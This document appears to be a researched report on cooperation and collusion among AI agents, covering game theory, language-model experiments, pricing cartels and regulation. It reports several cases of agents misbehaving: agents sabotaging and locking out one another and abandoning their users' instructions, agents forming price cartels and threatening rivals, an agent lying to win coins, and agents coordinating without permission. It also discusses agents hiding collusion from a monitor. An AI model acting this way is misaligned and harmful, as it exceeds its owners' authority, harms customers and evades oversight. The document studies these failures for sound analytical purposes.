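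If B shares, A earns £5 by withholding and £3 by sharing. If B withholds, A earns £1 by withholding and nothing by sharing. A therefore earns more by withholding, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both withhold and earn £1 each, although they would have earned £3 each if both had shared. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. Better understanding and communication don't help, because each agent already knows everything about the game and would break a promise to share.

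**A binding contract** changes the payoffs. Suppose each firm agrees to pay the other £3 if its agent withholds data. If both agents withhold, the payments cancel out.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | £3, £3 | £3, £2 |
| **A withholds** | £2, £3 | £1, £1 |

Now A earns £3 by sharing, whatever B does. Withholding earns it £2 if B shares and £1 if B withholds. Sharing is better in both cases, and any payment above £2 would have had the same effect.

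Both firms have to sign the contract. If only A promised to pay, A's agent would share, B's would withhold, and A would earn nothing. The firms also need someone who can check whether each agent shared its data and can collect any money owed, which is one reason logs and verified identities matter for cooperation.

**Repetition** can work without a contract. Suppose the game goes on forever and each agent shares until the other withholds, then withholds permanently. Let δ be how much the next round counts compared with the present one. An agent that always shares earns

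3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that withholds today earns £5 now and £1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that sharing is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ ½. Withholding gains the agent £2 today but loses it £2 in every later round. If each round counts half as much as the one before (δ = ½), those later losses are worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = £2 today, which equals the gain.

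The number δ can also stand for the chance that the two agents will meet again, so they need at least an even chance of another round to keep cooperating. They must also not know which round is the last. If they did, both would withhold in that round, so neither would have a reason to share in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Permanent punishment is also fragile, since a single lost message would end cooperation for good. The strategy "tit-for-tat" shares at first and then copies the other agent's last move. Dafoe and colleagues note that it starts friendly, retaliates when the other agent defects and forgives afterwards. It is also simple enough for the other agent to recognise.

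**A mediator** makes the choice on the agents' behalf. Suppose a data broker announces that it will share for both firms if both delegate the decision to it, and will withhold for a firm that delegates alone. If B delegates, A earns £3 by delegating too, £1 by withholding and nothing by sharing on its own. If B doesn't delegate, delegating gives A the same result as withholding. Delegating is therefore never worse for A than withholding, and it is better when B also delegates. No money changes hands, but both firms have to trust the broker to follow its rule.

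**Reputation** extends the effect of repeated interaction to agents that may never meet again. If other firms can see that A withheld data from B, they can withhold theirs from A. But a simple record can mislead them, because an agent that withholds data only from known cheats looks like a cheat itself unless the record also shows whom it withheld from.

**Sanctions** let agents punish one another directly. If B's agent could pay £1 to take £3 from A after A withheld its data, A would be left with £2 and would have done better by sharing. But punishing A costs B £1, so unless B expects the punishment to improve A's future behaviour, B would rather leave it to someone else. This creates a second social dilemma about who enforces the rules.

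Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repetition and sufficiently detailed reputations can all support cooperation among selfish agents, provided that future payoffs carry enough weight in the last two. Suppose a game has a stable outcome, in which no player gains by changing its choice alone, and another outcome that every player prefers. Each mechanism can make the payoffs of the better outcome stable too. But the worse outcome may also remain stable, so the agents still have to find the better one. For example, if every agent expects the others to reject a contract and withhold, none of them gains by acting differently.

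### Comparing the mechanisms on language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models find it. Their six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before it answers and one that doesn't. The models played a prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas:

- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets a $2 bonus at the other's expense.
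- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns.
- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a fund that benefits all of them.

When a game used a contract or a mediator, each model proposed one, the models voted, and they then played under the winning proposal. Repeated games had an 80% chance of continuing after each round.

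The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. The first column of scores assumes that all six models are equally common. For the second, Tewolde and colleagues simulated 1,000 steps in which models that earned more became more common, as they might if users switched to them.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
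|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including partners' histories | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Reputation, own history only | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The second column is the best argument for changing the game the agents play. Without a mechanism, selection eliminates the models that sometimes cooperate, because the others take advantage of them. In that case, a developer that trained a generous agent would lose customers to one that didn't. With a contract, a mediator or repeated play, the models that cooperate with one another earn the most and spread.

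The reputation scores are surprising because, under the theory, a detailed reputation is no weaker than a contract. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. They also expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of decisions under reputation, much more often than under other mechanisms. Adding the histories of past partners, which should help models distinguish punishment from cheating, made the results worse.

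Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 9 September 2026) suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can use them to decide what to do. A contract states the new payoffs. A mediator reduces the choice to whether to delegate. With a reputation record, the agent must work out what the partner's past behaviour implies about the partner and how to respond. Tewolde cautions that the experiment compared particular versions of each mechanism, and that a reputation system with an agreed rule for judging past behaviour might do much better.

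Contracts and mediators needed at least one model to design a good proposal, and one was often enough because the others could vote for it. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did. The trust game was harder. For most models, only 50% to 67% of proposals made cooperation stable, compared with 83% for Claude. Mediators worked less well than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available.

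### Why sanctions work less well for agents than for people

In human experiments, people usually contribute more to a common fund when they can punish free-riders. Research on language models first tested whether they could limit their use of shared resources without the threat of punishment. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, smaller models used up the resources they shared.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added sanctions to a public goods game, which seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a fund, which grew by 60% before its members divided it equally. In a fund with seven members, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. Agents could join a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend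 one token to give another agent one token or take three away from it.

The older chat models cooperated well. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in the study the experiment was based on. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed 5.4. But the chat models didn't enforce cooperation as people do. People in the original study punished more often than they rewarded, while GPT-4o never punished.

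Punishment can also leave a group worse off than if nobody had contributed or punished. OpenAI's o3-mini, on its highest reasoning setting, contributed 12.6 tokens on average but earned only 37 a round. If all its copies had contributed nothing and punished nobody, they would have earned 40. Contributions increase the group's total and rewards only transfer tokens between copies, so the loss must have come from punishments.

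These models are now old, but *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also finds that sanctions fail. Punishment raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens but brought no gain among language-model agents of any size tested, because they punished the wrong agents. People who free-ride sometimes take revenge on those who punish them, but revenge doesn't explain the agents' mistakes, since the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to the punishment it gave in the next. An operator that wants sanctions may therefore do better to apply them by a fixed rule, such as an automatic fine, than to leave them to the agents.

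### Paying an agent to help

Selfish agents may also neglect work that mainly benefits others, such as checking a claim before another agent relies on it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested how current models respond when their reward for such work changes.

In the experiment, an agent could earn 0.35 points by answering its own question. Alternatively, it could pay a fee *k* to look up a hidden danger in another agent's task, so that it could warn that agent. The warning made the team succeed, which was worth 1 point in total. Malenfant varied the share α of that point that went to the agent that had checked. Checking therefore paid off for the agent only if

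α > 0.35 + *k*.

For example, with a fee of 0.10, an agent that receives 40% of the team's point gives up 0.45 by checking and gains 0.40. The agent loses 0.05, although the team gains much more than the check costs.

GPT-5.6 Sol followed this formula closely. It never checked when doing so would have left it 0.05 points worse off, and always checked when doing so would have left it 0.05 points better off, so a small change in who gets the credit took the model from never helping to always helping. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched near the predicted point, though it checked in about 15% of cases just below that point.

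In a version of the game where Malenfant scripted the other agent's behaviour, Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the cases where doing so left it worse off. It understood the payoffs perfectly, and its stated reasons sometimes put the other agent's safety ahead of its own score. In the full game, where the other agent also made its own decisions, Fable checked in 56% of cases when checking didn't lower its score and in 6% when checking lowered it by 0.15, and the team never succeeded. An owner therefore can't assume that an agent that checks without an incentive in one setting will do so in another.

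### Training agents to cooperate

Developers can try to make cooperation more dependable through training. The obvious method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that this can instead make cooperation less dependable. They trained several open models on three two-player games, rewarding each agent for its own score. All the models became greedy, including those that had cooperated at the start.

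One of the games, Trust-and-Split, has players divide coins over several rounds. In each round, a coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, depending on the rock-paper-scissors hands they privately hold. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. Both earn the most over time if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more. The greedily trained agents told the truth about their hands, but each then asked for all the coins.

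Agents trained to maximise the two players' combined score worked well together, earning 49.9 a round, but they were easy to exploit. When paired with greedy agents, they earned 17.5 and the greedy agents earned 50.6. An owner would therefore have a reason not to use such an agent with unfamiliar agents, even though it does well with others trained the same way.

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate only with those that cooperate back. They adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes the signal that tells the model whether to repeat an action. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training uses only the agent's own advantage, *A*₁. The new signal is

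*A*₁ + βγ*A*₂*S*,

where *A*₂ is the other player's advantage, *S* sums up how well the agent itself has done in earlier rounds, γ discounts distant rounds and β sets the strength of the effect. For example, suppose sharing costs the agent 1 and gives the other player 2, and βγ is 1. If things have been going well and *S* is 1, the signal is −1 + 2 = 1, so training encourages sharing. If the other player has been taking advantage and *S* is −1, the signal is −1 − 2 = −3, and training discourages it.

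In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way earned 41.6 with one another, compared with 27.5 for a pair of greedy agents. Against greedy agents, they earned 26.2 while their opponents earned 30.0, so they lost much less than the unconditional cooperators did. Piche and colleagues then trained a new agent to beat them, and it learned to cooperate because that was its best option. An agent trained in the same way against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat. It sometimes claimed, for instance, that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and the larger model went along with it.

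The reciprocal agents were not entirely fair to unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 while their partners earned 37.1. The method was also unreliable. Two of eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts to train a model from a different family failed. The method requires access to the other player's rewards during training, which a company can arrange among its own agents but would struggle to arrange with a rival's.

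Training on results alone can teach agents the wrong lesson, even when they all share the goal of team success. In Malenfant's game, an automatic method for rewriting an agent's instructions raised team success with the model Muse Spark 1.1 from 22% to 100%, but the share of cases in which agents checked for danger fell from 51% to 0.3%. The agents had learned that the most attractive option was always the dangerous one, so they avoided it without checking. When Malenfant changed this pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one version and to zero in another.

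Malenfant's remedy is to train on pairs of cases that look identical but contain different dangers, and to reward a check only for how much it improves the outcome. Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.8 then almost always checked, warned and acted on warnings. Three smaller open models learned to check but often ignored the warnings they received.

### Three agents, one codebase

Agents in real work may not know that they are in a social dilemma or what the others want. An Anthropic experiment came closer to these conditions, because its agents started without an agreed game or set of payoffs. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite one program in different languages (Rust, Go and TypeScript) and gave them four hours. It ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

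The paper sorted the outcomes into four kinds. In a settlement by force, one agent shut the others out, for example by cancelling their access to the machine. In a settlement by passivity, all but one agent gave up. In a truce, all the agents agreed on how to end the conflict. In the remaining runs, the agents never settled the conflict.

Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. These agents repeatedly failed to consider that the others might have their own instructions, so they interpreted every change to the program as an attack. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its version identify itself as the TypeScript one so that the TypeScript agent's software would leave it alone.

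With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs across models, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions, left notes apologising for their sabotage, removed their malicious code and asked a person to intervene. They had begun to show what Dafoe and colleagues call understanding and communication.

The truces include runs in which one agent locked the others out before restoring their access. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated, and that they can take forceful action more quickly. The 98% figure also comes from copies of a single model. Copies may recognise one another's reasoning more easily, so the result doesn't show how Mythos 5 would deal with another company's agent.

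A truce between agents can also fail their users. The Go and TypeScript agents dropped their users' instructions after losing a tournament for the fastest program. The agents had invented the tournament themselves, and their users had never agreed to it. It worked as a commitment device, and the losers honoured the result although nothing forced them to.

A contract between the delivery firms would avoid this problem because the firms themselves would sign it. Owners could get some of the same protection by deciding in advance what their agents may concede. For instance, an agent might be allowed to agree to an hour's wait but have to ask before dropping its task. The owner of the codebase could also change the rules so that only one agent at a time can reserve the right to replace the program. The others would then discover the conflict when their requests failed, before any agent had sabotaged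 anything.

### Cooperation on unequal terms

A mechanism can raise the total payoff and still leave some agents badly off. Under contracts, with all six models equally common, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if every agent had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557 and GPT-4o 0.450. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" to models that defected. In their simulation, the problem went away as defectors became rarer, but an agent could still lose its owner money in the meantime.

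An agent may also cooperate because it believes its partner is similar and expects it to make the same decision. Tewolde reports experiments in which agents were told how similar they were to their partner. They cooperated more when the reported similarity was higher, but cooperation rose almost as much when the score came from arbitrary comparisons unrelated to how the partner would play. A dishonest agent could therefore try to win cooperation by claiming to be similar.

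Commitment creates a different danger, because an agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. Suppose firm A's agent can bind itself and firm B's cannot. A's agent could commit to sharing data if B shares and pays £1.50, and to withholding it otherwise. If B accepts, it earns £3 − £1.50 = £1.50. If it refuses, A withholds and B can earn at most £1. B therefore accepts, and A earns £3 + £1.50 = £4.50. The commitment solves the prisoner's dilemma, since both firms earn more than £1, but A takes most of the benefit.

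If both agents make the same threat at the same time, neither gives in, both withhold cooperation, and they return to the original dilemma. In the game of chicken, they crash. The order in which agents can commit therefore matters, and agents may race to commit before they understand the situation.

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can also use understanding and communication to coerce others, by finding their weaknesses and deceiving them. They still expect widespread improvements in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. They argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, as when two chess players both train, while gains in cooperation add up. This hypothesis depends on the skills being widely shared, so it gives little reassurance to a small firm whose simple agent faces a much more capable one.

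A marketplace could reduce this inequality by allowing only commitments that both sides sign. This would rule out A's threat but permit the contract that pays £3 to a firm whose partner withholds. A could still refuse to sign unless B paid for its signature, but it could no longer bind itself to refuse every better offer. Contracts that benefit both signatories can still harm customers, so the marketplace would have to distinguish harmful contracts from useful ones to prevent cartels.

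### From games to real work

The games leave out much of what makes cooperation hard. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone can see whether an agent cooperated. But one of the delivery firms' agents could share hour-old traffic data and claim to have kept its promise. A real contract would have to specify how fresh the data must be and who checks it. The contract also assumes that the firms can compensate each other with money. Tewolde and colleagues point out that payment doesn't work for everything, such as an object its owner is emotionally attached to.

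More complicated mechanisms may also confuse weaker agents. When Tewolde and colleagues added a stag hunt, a game in which players only need to trust each other in order to cooperate, contracts were the only mechanism that failed to get GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B to cooperate reliably. A platform whose users bring many different agents might therefore prefer a simpler mechanism to the one with the highest average score.

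The evidence that incentives matter is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues found large effects from changing the rules, and Malenfant found that several newer models responded to small changes in payoffs. Both experiments stated the payoffs in the instructions, but real agents often have to guess what an action is worth to their owner and to everyone else. An agent that misjudges these amounts may reject a contract that would benefit it.

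Tewolde proposes a "mechanism card" for each design, similar to the documents that AI companies publish about their models. It would list the mechanism's requirements, its theoretical guarantees, the tested version's performance and any safety failures that testers observed. For the delivery firms' contract, the card could state that the contract needs a trusted record of who shared what, and that a payment of £2 or less gives an agent no reason to prefer sharing when the other firm shares.

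## How can wanted cooperation be told apart from collusion?

Two delivery firms' agents could use the same skill to share traffic data and to overcharge customers. Suppose the agents also set a delivery fee each morning, with the same payoffs as in the data-sharing game. Both firms earn more if both charge a high fee, but each gains by undercutting the other. A contract, a mediator or repeated play can therefore keep fees high, just as it can keep the firms sharing data. The only difference is the effect on customers, who get faster deliveries when the firms share data but pay more when they keep fees high.

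Training that teaches agents to cooperate can also make them better at colluding. Piche and colleagues taught agents to cooperate only with partners that cooperate in return, and an agent with that habit would also cooperate reliably with other members of a cartel.

### Three test cases

Cooperation among agents is collusion when it harms others or when the agents' principals did not approve it.

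A shared work plan normally meets both criteria. When Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum for finding security flaws, it told them to review one another's findings, and the agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The agents in the Hugging Face incident divided up work and shared tools in much the same way, so the division of labour alone would not have distinguished the two groups. But OpenAI had meant the agents in that incident to work alone, and their work harmed another company.

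Principals may be pleased when their agents agree on a price floor. If approval were the only test, two firms could make any cartel acceptable by endorsing it, so the definition of collusion also has to count harm to customers. But not every loss should count as harm. If two delivery firms combine their rounds and cut their fees, a third firm may lose business, and few people would call that collusion. The harm has to be the loss of something that the rules of the setting protect, such as customers' chance to buy from competing sellers.

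Agents that cover for one another may harm only the company that owns them. When the warehouse's fraud checker approves every booking, for example, the victim is the warehouse, which owns both agents and would never have agreed to this. But sanction shouldn't require explicit approval. In *Agents of Chaos*, nobody had authorised Doug to warn Mira about a suspicious researcher, yet the warning protected their owner. Since owners can't list every helpful exchange in advance, it makes more sense to ask whether an owner who knew all the facts would object.

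### Anthropic's pricing experiment

Anthropic tested whether agents would collude when each aimed to maximise its own profit. Three to eight agents played a pricing game in which every seller paid a wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war would destroy everyone's margin and offered to "coordinate who covers which niches". By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

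When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public price list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence than a written agreement. Fierce competition would also push sellers with identical goods and costs to the same price, close to that cost. If they all charge well above cost, they probably aren't competing. Anthropic doesn't report the price levels or the number of runs, so it's unclear how much customers lost or how often the agents colluded.

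### Earlier studies and replications

Calvano and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that simpler programs could reach prices above the competitive level without communicating, as Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning, and learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. Other economists replied that some such results arise because the programs stop trying alternatives too early. In real markets, Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

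*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) extended this work to language models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes their experiment and partly repeats it. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit, but the agents couldn't exchange messages and didn't know how demand depended on price. Prices settled above the competitive level under two versions of the instructions, neither of which mentioned collusion. Prices were lower when the instructions reminded agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

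To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war. The agents then set higher prices. This is better evidence than the agents' own explanations because it shows that changing the notes changed the behaviour.

Garra found that wording had the same effect with DeepSeek-V3.1, but prices were lower overall. Under the instructions that had produced the highest prices with GPT-4, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% under the other instructions.

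The choice of model matters even more. Lee had four sellers compete for 200 rounds, with 20 runs for each combination of models. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is what a monopolist would earn, profits averaged 0.79 in markets run entirely by Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.72 in those run by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.24 in those run by a DeepSeek model.

Markets run by GPT-5 nano scored −0.15, although their agents were not competing. Their average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and so many customers stopped buying that profits collapsed. In four of the Gemini runs, the agents kept their opening price of 3.00 and called this stable cooperation, while earning less than half the competitive profit. Customers can therefore pay more than a cartel would charge even when the sellers gain nothing. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as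 possible, so the ranking may not apply to stronger models.

### Why sellers need no messages

Economic theory explains how sellers can keep prices high without talking. Suppose *n* sellers offer identical goods at the same cost, and customers buy from the cheapest seller, dividing equally if several tie. If all the sellers charge the same high price, they earn a total profit of Π each round, so each earns Π/*n*. A seller that cuts its price by a penny gets almost all of Π for one round. If the others then sell at cost forever, it earns no profit afterwards.

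As before, let δ be how much each round counts compared with the one before it. Keeping the high price is worth Π/*n* + δΠ/*n* + δ²Π/*n* + …, which adds up to Π/(*n*(1 − δ)). Undercutting is worth Π. The high price can therefore last if

Π/(*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is about 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. Suppose the sellers can earn 480 a round between them and δ is 0.8. Each of three sellers gets 160 a round, which is worth 160/0.2 = 800 over time, so none gains by taking 480 at once. Each of eight sellers gets only 60 a round, worth 300 over time, and would do better to undercut the others and take the 480.

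Sellers don't need to exchange messages to make this calculation. A seller can propose a higher price by charging it and waiting to see whether the others follow. Sellers don't need to state the threat of punishment either, because each can work out that its rivals would respond to a price cut. They only need to see one another's prices or infer them quickly from their own sales.

In theory, sellers who are patient enough can sustain any price from cost up to the monopoly price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the theory doesn't predict which of these prices a given set of agents will reach.

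In experiments, adding sellers eventually brings prices down. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran markets of two to five agents based on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. The agents' instructions corresponded to a δ of 0.95, above the minimum of 0.8 that the formula gives for collusion among five sellers. The formula applies only roughly because their products were not identical, but the agents seem to have failed to coordinate despite being patient enough to do so. Anthropic reports collusion in groups of up to eight, so having five sellers does not reliably prevent it.

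Language models also punish undercutting less than the theory assumes. After the first 30 rounds of Lee's experiment, Claude and Gemini agents responded to a new undercut with a price cut in the next round only about a fifth of the time. In mixed markets, the Gemini agents tended to hold the highest stable price and earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents, which charged a few cents less. Prices may therefore stay high partly because models generally avoid price wars, and a seller with a more aggressive agent could exploit that.

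### Closing channels and limiting information

A marketplace can forbid private messages between sellers' agents. This removes the easiest way to agree on a price floor and gives investigators a clear violation to look for. But in most of the pricing experiments, prices rose without such a channel.

Closing communication channels also prevents useful coordination. In Anthropic's queueing test, agents with no other way to coordinate flooded a system with millions of requests. Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents agree on shared practices might solve such problems. A marketplace could let agents discuss delivery times and faults but not prices, though they might then hide price signals in permitted messages.

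Limiting what sellers know about one another makes undercutting harder to punish. If the other sellers take *k* rounds to notice a price cut, the seller that made it earns Π in each of those rounds, and the condition for a stable high price becomes δ*ᵏ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With three sellers, a delay of five rounds raises the threshold for δ from 0.67 to 0.92.

Keppo and colleagues denied one of two agents access to its rival's past prices. With the DeepSeek model, prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level. With GPT-5-mini, they fell from 57% to 42%, so the proportional benefit depends on the model. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they set a price every round using a full history that included rivals' prices. Agents that used summaries of their own profits and changed their strategy only occasionally moved towards competitive prices. These agents also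 chose a range of prices instead of a single one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of information.

Customers need to see prices to compare them, and a seller's agent can look at a public website as easily as a customer can. Restrictions are therefore more practical for data that sellers don't publish, such as a rival's sales or planned discounts. But Keppo and colleagues point out that rental data shows both what competing landlords charge and what tenants are willing to pay, and they cite work showing that limits on customer data can leave customers worse off.

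### Mixing different models

There is only weak evidence that mixing agents from different developers prevents collusion, though such agents might find it harder to predict one another. Across all of Lee's markets, mixed groups averaged 0.31 on the profit scale and groups of one model averaged 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two Gemini and two Claude agents reached 0.92, more than either model did among its own copies. A market with one agent from each of the four developers averaged only 0.02, but that result is not statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested.

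The effect of pairing different agents depends on how they differ. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning program, the two never settled on a stable high price in 1,000 rounds, apparently because the program didn't respond to the language model's attempts to keep prices steady. Pairing a large language model with a smaller one barely reduced prices, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one.

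A regulator that required diversity would also force some firms to use a pricing tool they considered worse. And instability can hurt customers. Two GPT agents were enough to stop most of Lee's markets from settling, but in the markets they shared with Gemini, 8 of 20 runs ended with prices far above the monopoly level. Owners still have good reasons to mix models to avoid correlated failures, but they shouldn't count on it to prevent collusion.

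### Instructions against enforced rules

The simplest measure is to tell agents not to collude. Three experiments tested such instructions, and two also compared them with financial penalties.

In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two firms chose how much to produce of two goods. They could collude by each taking over the market for one good. Some groups had no rules, some had a written ban on collusion in their instructions, and some had a public set of rules with penalties. A program used fixed formulas to check the published quantities for suspicious patterns. A flagged firm first received a warning, then a fine of 35% to 100% of its profit for the round, and as a last resort a suspension. Firms could also earn back good standing.

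The penalties are meant to make collusion unprofitable, which happens when *pS* ≥ *G*, where *G* is the extra profit from colluding for a round, *p* is the chance of triggering a penalty and *S* is the penalty's expected cost. For example, if colluding for a round brings in an extra $100 and the chance of a penalty is 25%, the penalty has to cost at least $400.

Garra compared a warning that the market was being monitored with a penalty that grew with how far and how long a firm had overcharged. Keppo and colleagues tested only an instruction to avoid collusion. The table shows the results. Garra's results are for the version of the instructions that led to higher prices.

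| Experiment and measure | No rule | Instruction or warning | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues:** runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| **Garra:** price, where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| **Keppo and colleagues:** price compared with competitive level | +57% | −29% | not tested |

Penalties worked in both experiments that tried them, but the effect of instructions varied widely, even for the same model. In Keppo and colleagues' test, a simple instruction brought GPT-5-mini's prices down almost to cost. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' test, the written ban raised the model's average collusion score from 2.93 to 3.60 on a scale from 0 to 4. The games and the wording were different, so an instruction that works in one market may fail in another. An instruction that works as well as Keppo and colleagues' did also wipes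 out most of a seller's profit. Sellers would therefore have a reason to delete it, and outsiders would have trouble checking whether they had.

The case for penalties also has weak points. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, the program that imposed fines checked for much the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so agents might have learned to avoid those patterns while restricting competition in some other way. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests a real change, though fines may account for part of the drop. The rules also didn't deter most agents from the start, since 81 of the 90 runs with penalties led to at least one enforcement action.

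It is also unclear how much publishing the rules matters. Garra's agents didn't know about the penalty and saw only their reduced profits, yet their prices fell nearly to the competitive level. That experiment had only seven runs per condition. Publishing the rules is still fairer to honest sellers, who can check what triggers a fine and challenge mistakes. Garra lowered prices even more by adding a third seller that charged random prices near the competitive level, but a regulator can't easily create a new company in every market.

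All these penalties depend on someone who can see the whole market and take money from sellers. A marketplace operator could do both, but one that earns a percentage of each sale may benefit from high prices.

### Competition law

Competition law usually requires proof of an agreement between firms. The price floors in Anthropic's private channel look like one, though a court might still have to decide whether an agent's promise binds its owner. When agents only watch and respond to public prices, there may be no agreement, and firms have long been free to take account of their rivals' public prices. Lee notes that legal scholars still debate who should be liable if no person intended to collude.

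Authorities have had more success with shared software and data. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement targeted the use of competitors' non-public information in pricing algorithms, and Keppo and colleagues think their results on data access support that approach. But a settlement binds only its parties. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software that several firms use and that draws on competitors' data. It prohibits using such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and pressuring another firm into adopting the prices the software recommends. The law might still not cover two sellers whose separate agents respond to public prices.

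A legislature could go further and ban the outcome, for example by punishing firms whose prices stay high and move together. But prices also move together when costs rise for everyone, so honest sellers would need a way to defend themselves. Deciding whom to punish would also be difficult, because a penalty aimed at the price leader would miss the firms that profited most. In Lee's mixed markets, the agents that kept the price highest earned less than the agents that followed just below them.

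Bichler and colleagues argue that regulatory audits should cover both a firm's instructions to its agent and how the firm deploys it, including what history the agent sees, because deployment choices can decide whether prices rise.

### The training trade-off

Developers could try to train agents to cooperate when they should and refuse when they shouldn't. Anderson describes how training for one kind of situation may cause problems in another.

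Companies train models to work as sub-agents, which is useful for large projects but may also teach a model to accept work from any agent that sounds organised. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training was an important reason its agents deferred to one another in the Hugging Face incident. This is OpenAI's explanation of its own models' behaviour, and Anderson cites no comparison between models with and without the training. He suggests finding out whether Anthropic trains its models the same way, since they also coordinated without permission during the AI Security Institute's tests.

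Training agents to stand up to others poses a different danger. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Anthropic blamed the combination of this training and training specific to business tasks. It left both out when it trained Claude Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

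This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's explanation, because Anthropic changed the training and saw a different result. But Anthropic removed both kinds of training at once, so the result doesn't show which caused the cartels, and a new model may differ from its predecessor in other ways. The behaviour also came from a simulated business, so it doesn't show how often Claude would form a cartel for a real company.

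Rewarding agents for their individual contributions to a team might make them less deferential, but Anderson expects it to encourage them to claim credit for others' work or hide their own so that nobody can copy it. Developers could add another model to penalise bad behaviour during training. But if collusion still earns a high reward, agents may learn to hide their collusion from that model or to collude with it.

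## How do monitoring, governance and cooperative AI differ?

To stop sellers' agents from colluding on prices, someone has to detect the collusion, have the authority to fine the sellers, and set fines that make competing more profitable than colluding. Monitoring detects the collusion, governance provides the authority, and cooperative AI addresses how to design the fines.

| | Monitoring | Governance | Cooperative AI |
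|---|---|---|---|
| **What it changes** | What operators know and which actions they let through | Who has which duties and powers, and who pays for harm | The agents themselves, or the options and payoffs they face |
| **When it acts** | Mostly while agents are running | Before deployment, through rules, and after harm, through claims and penalties | Before agents meet, through training and design, and then in each exchange |
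| **Who must act** | Whoever runs the agents or the platform they share | Lawmakers, regulators, courts, insurers and the parties to contracts | Developers, and whoever writes the platform's rules |
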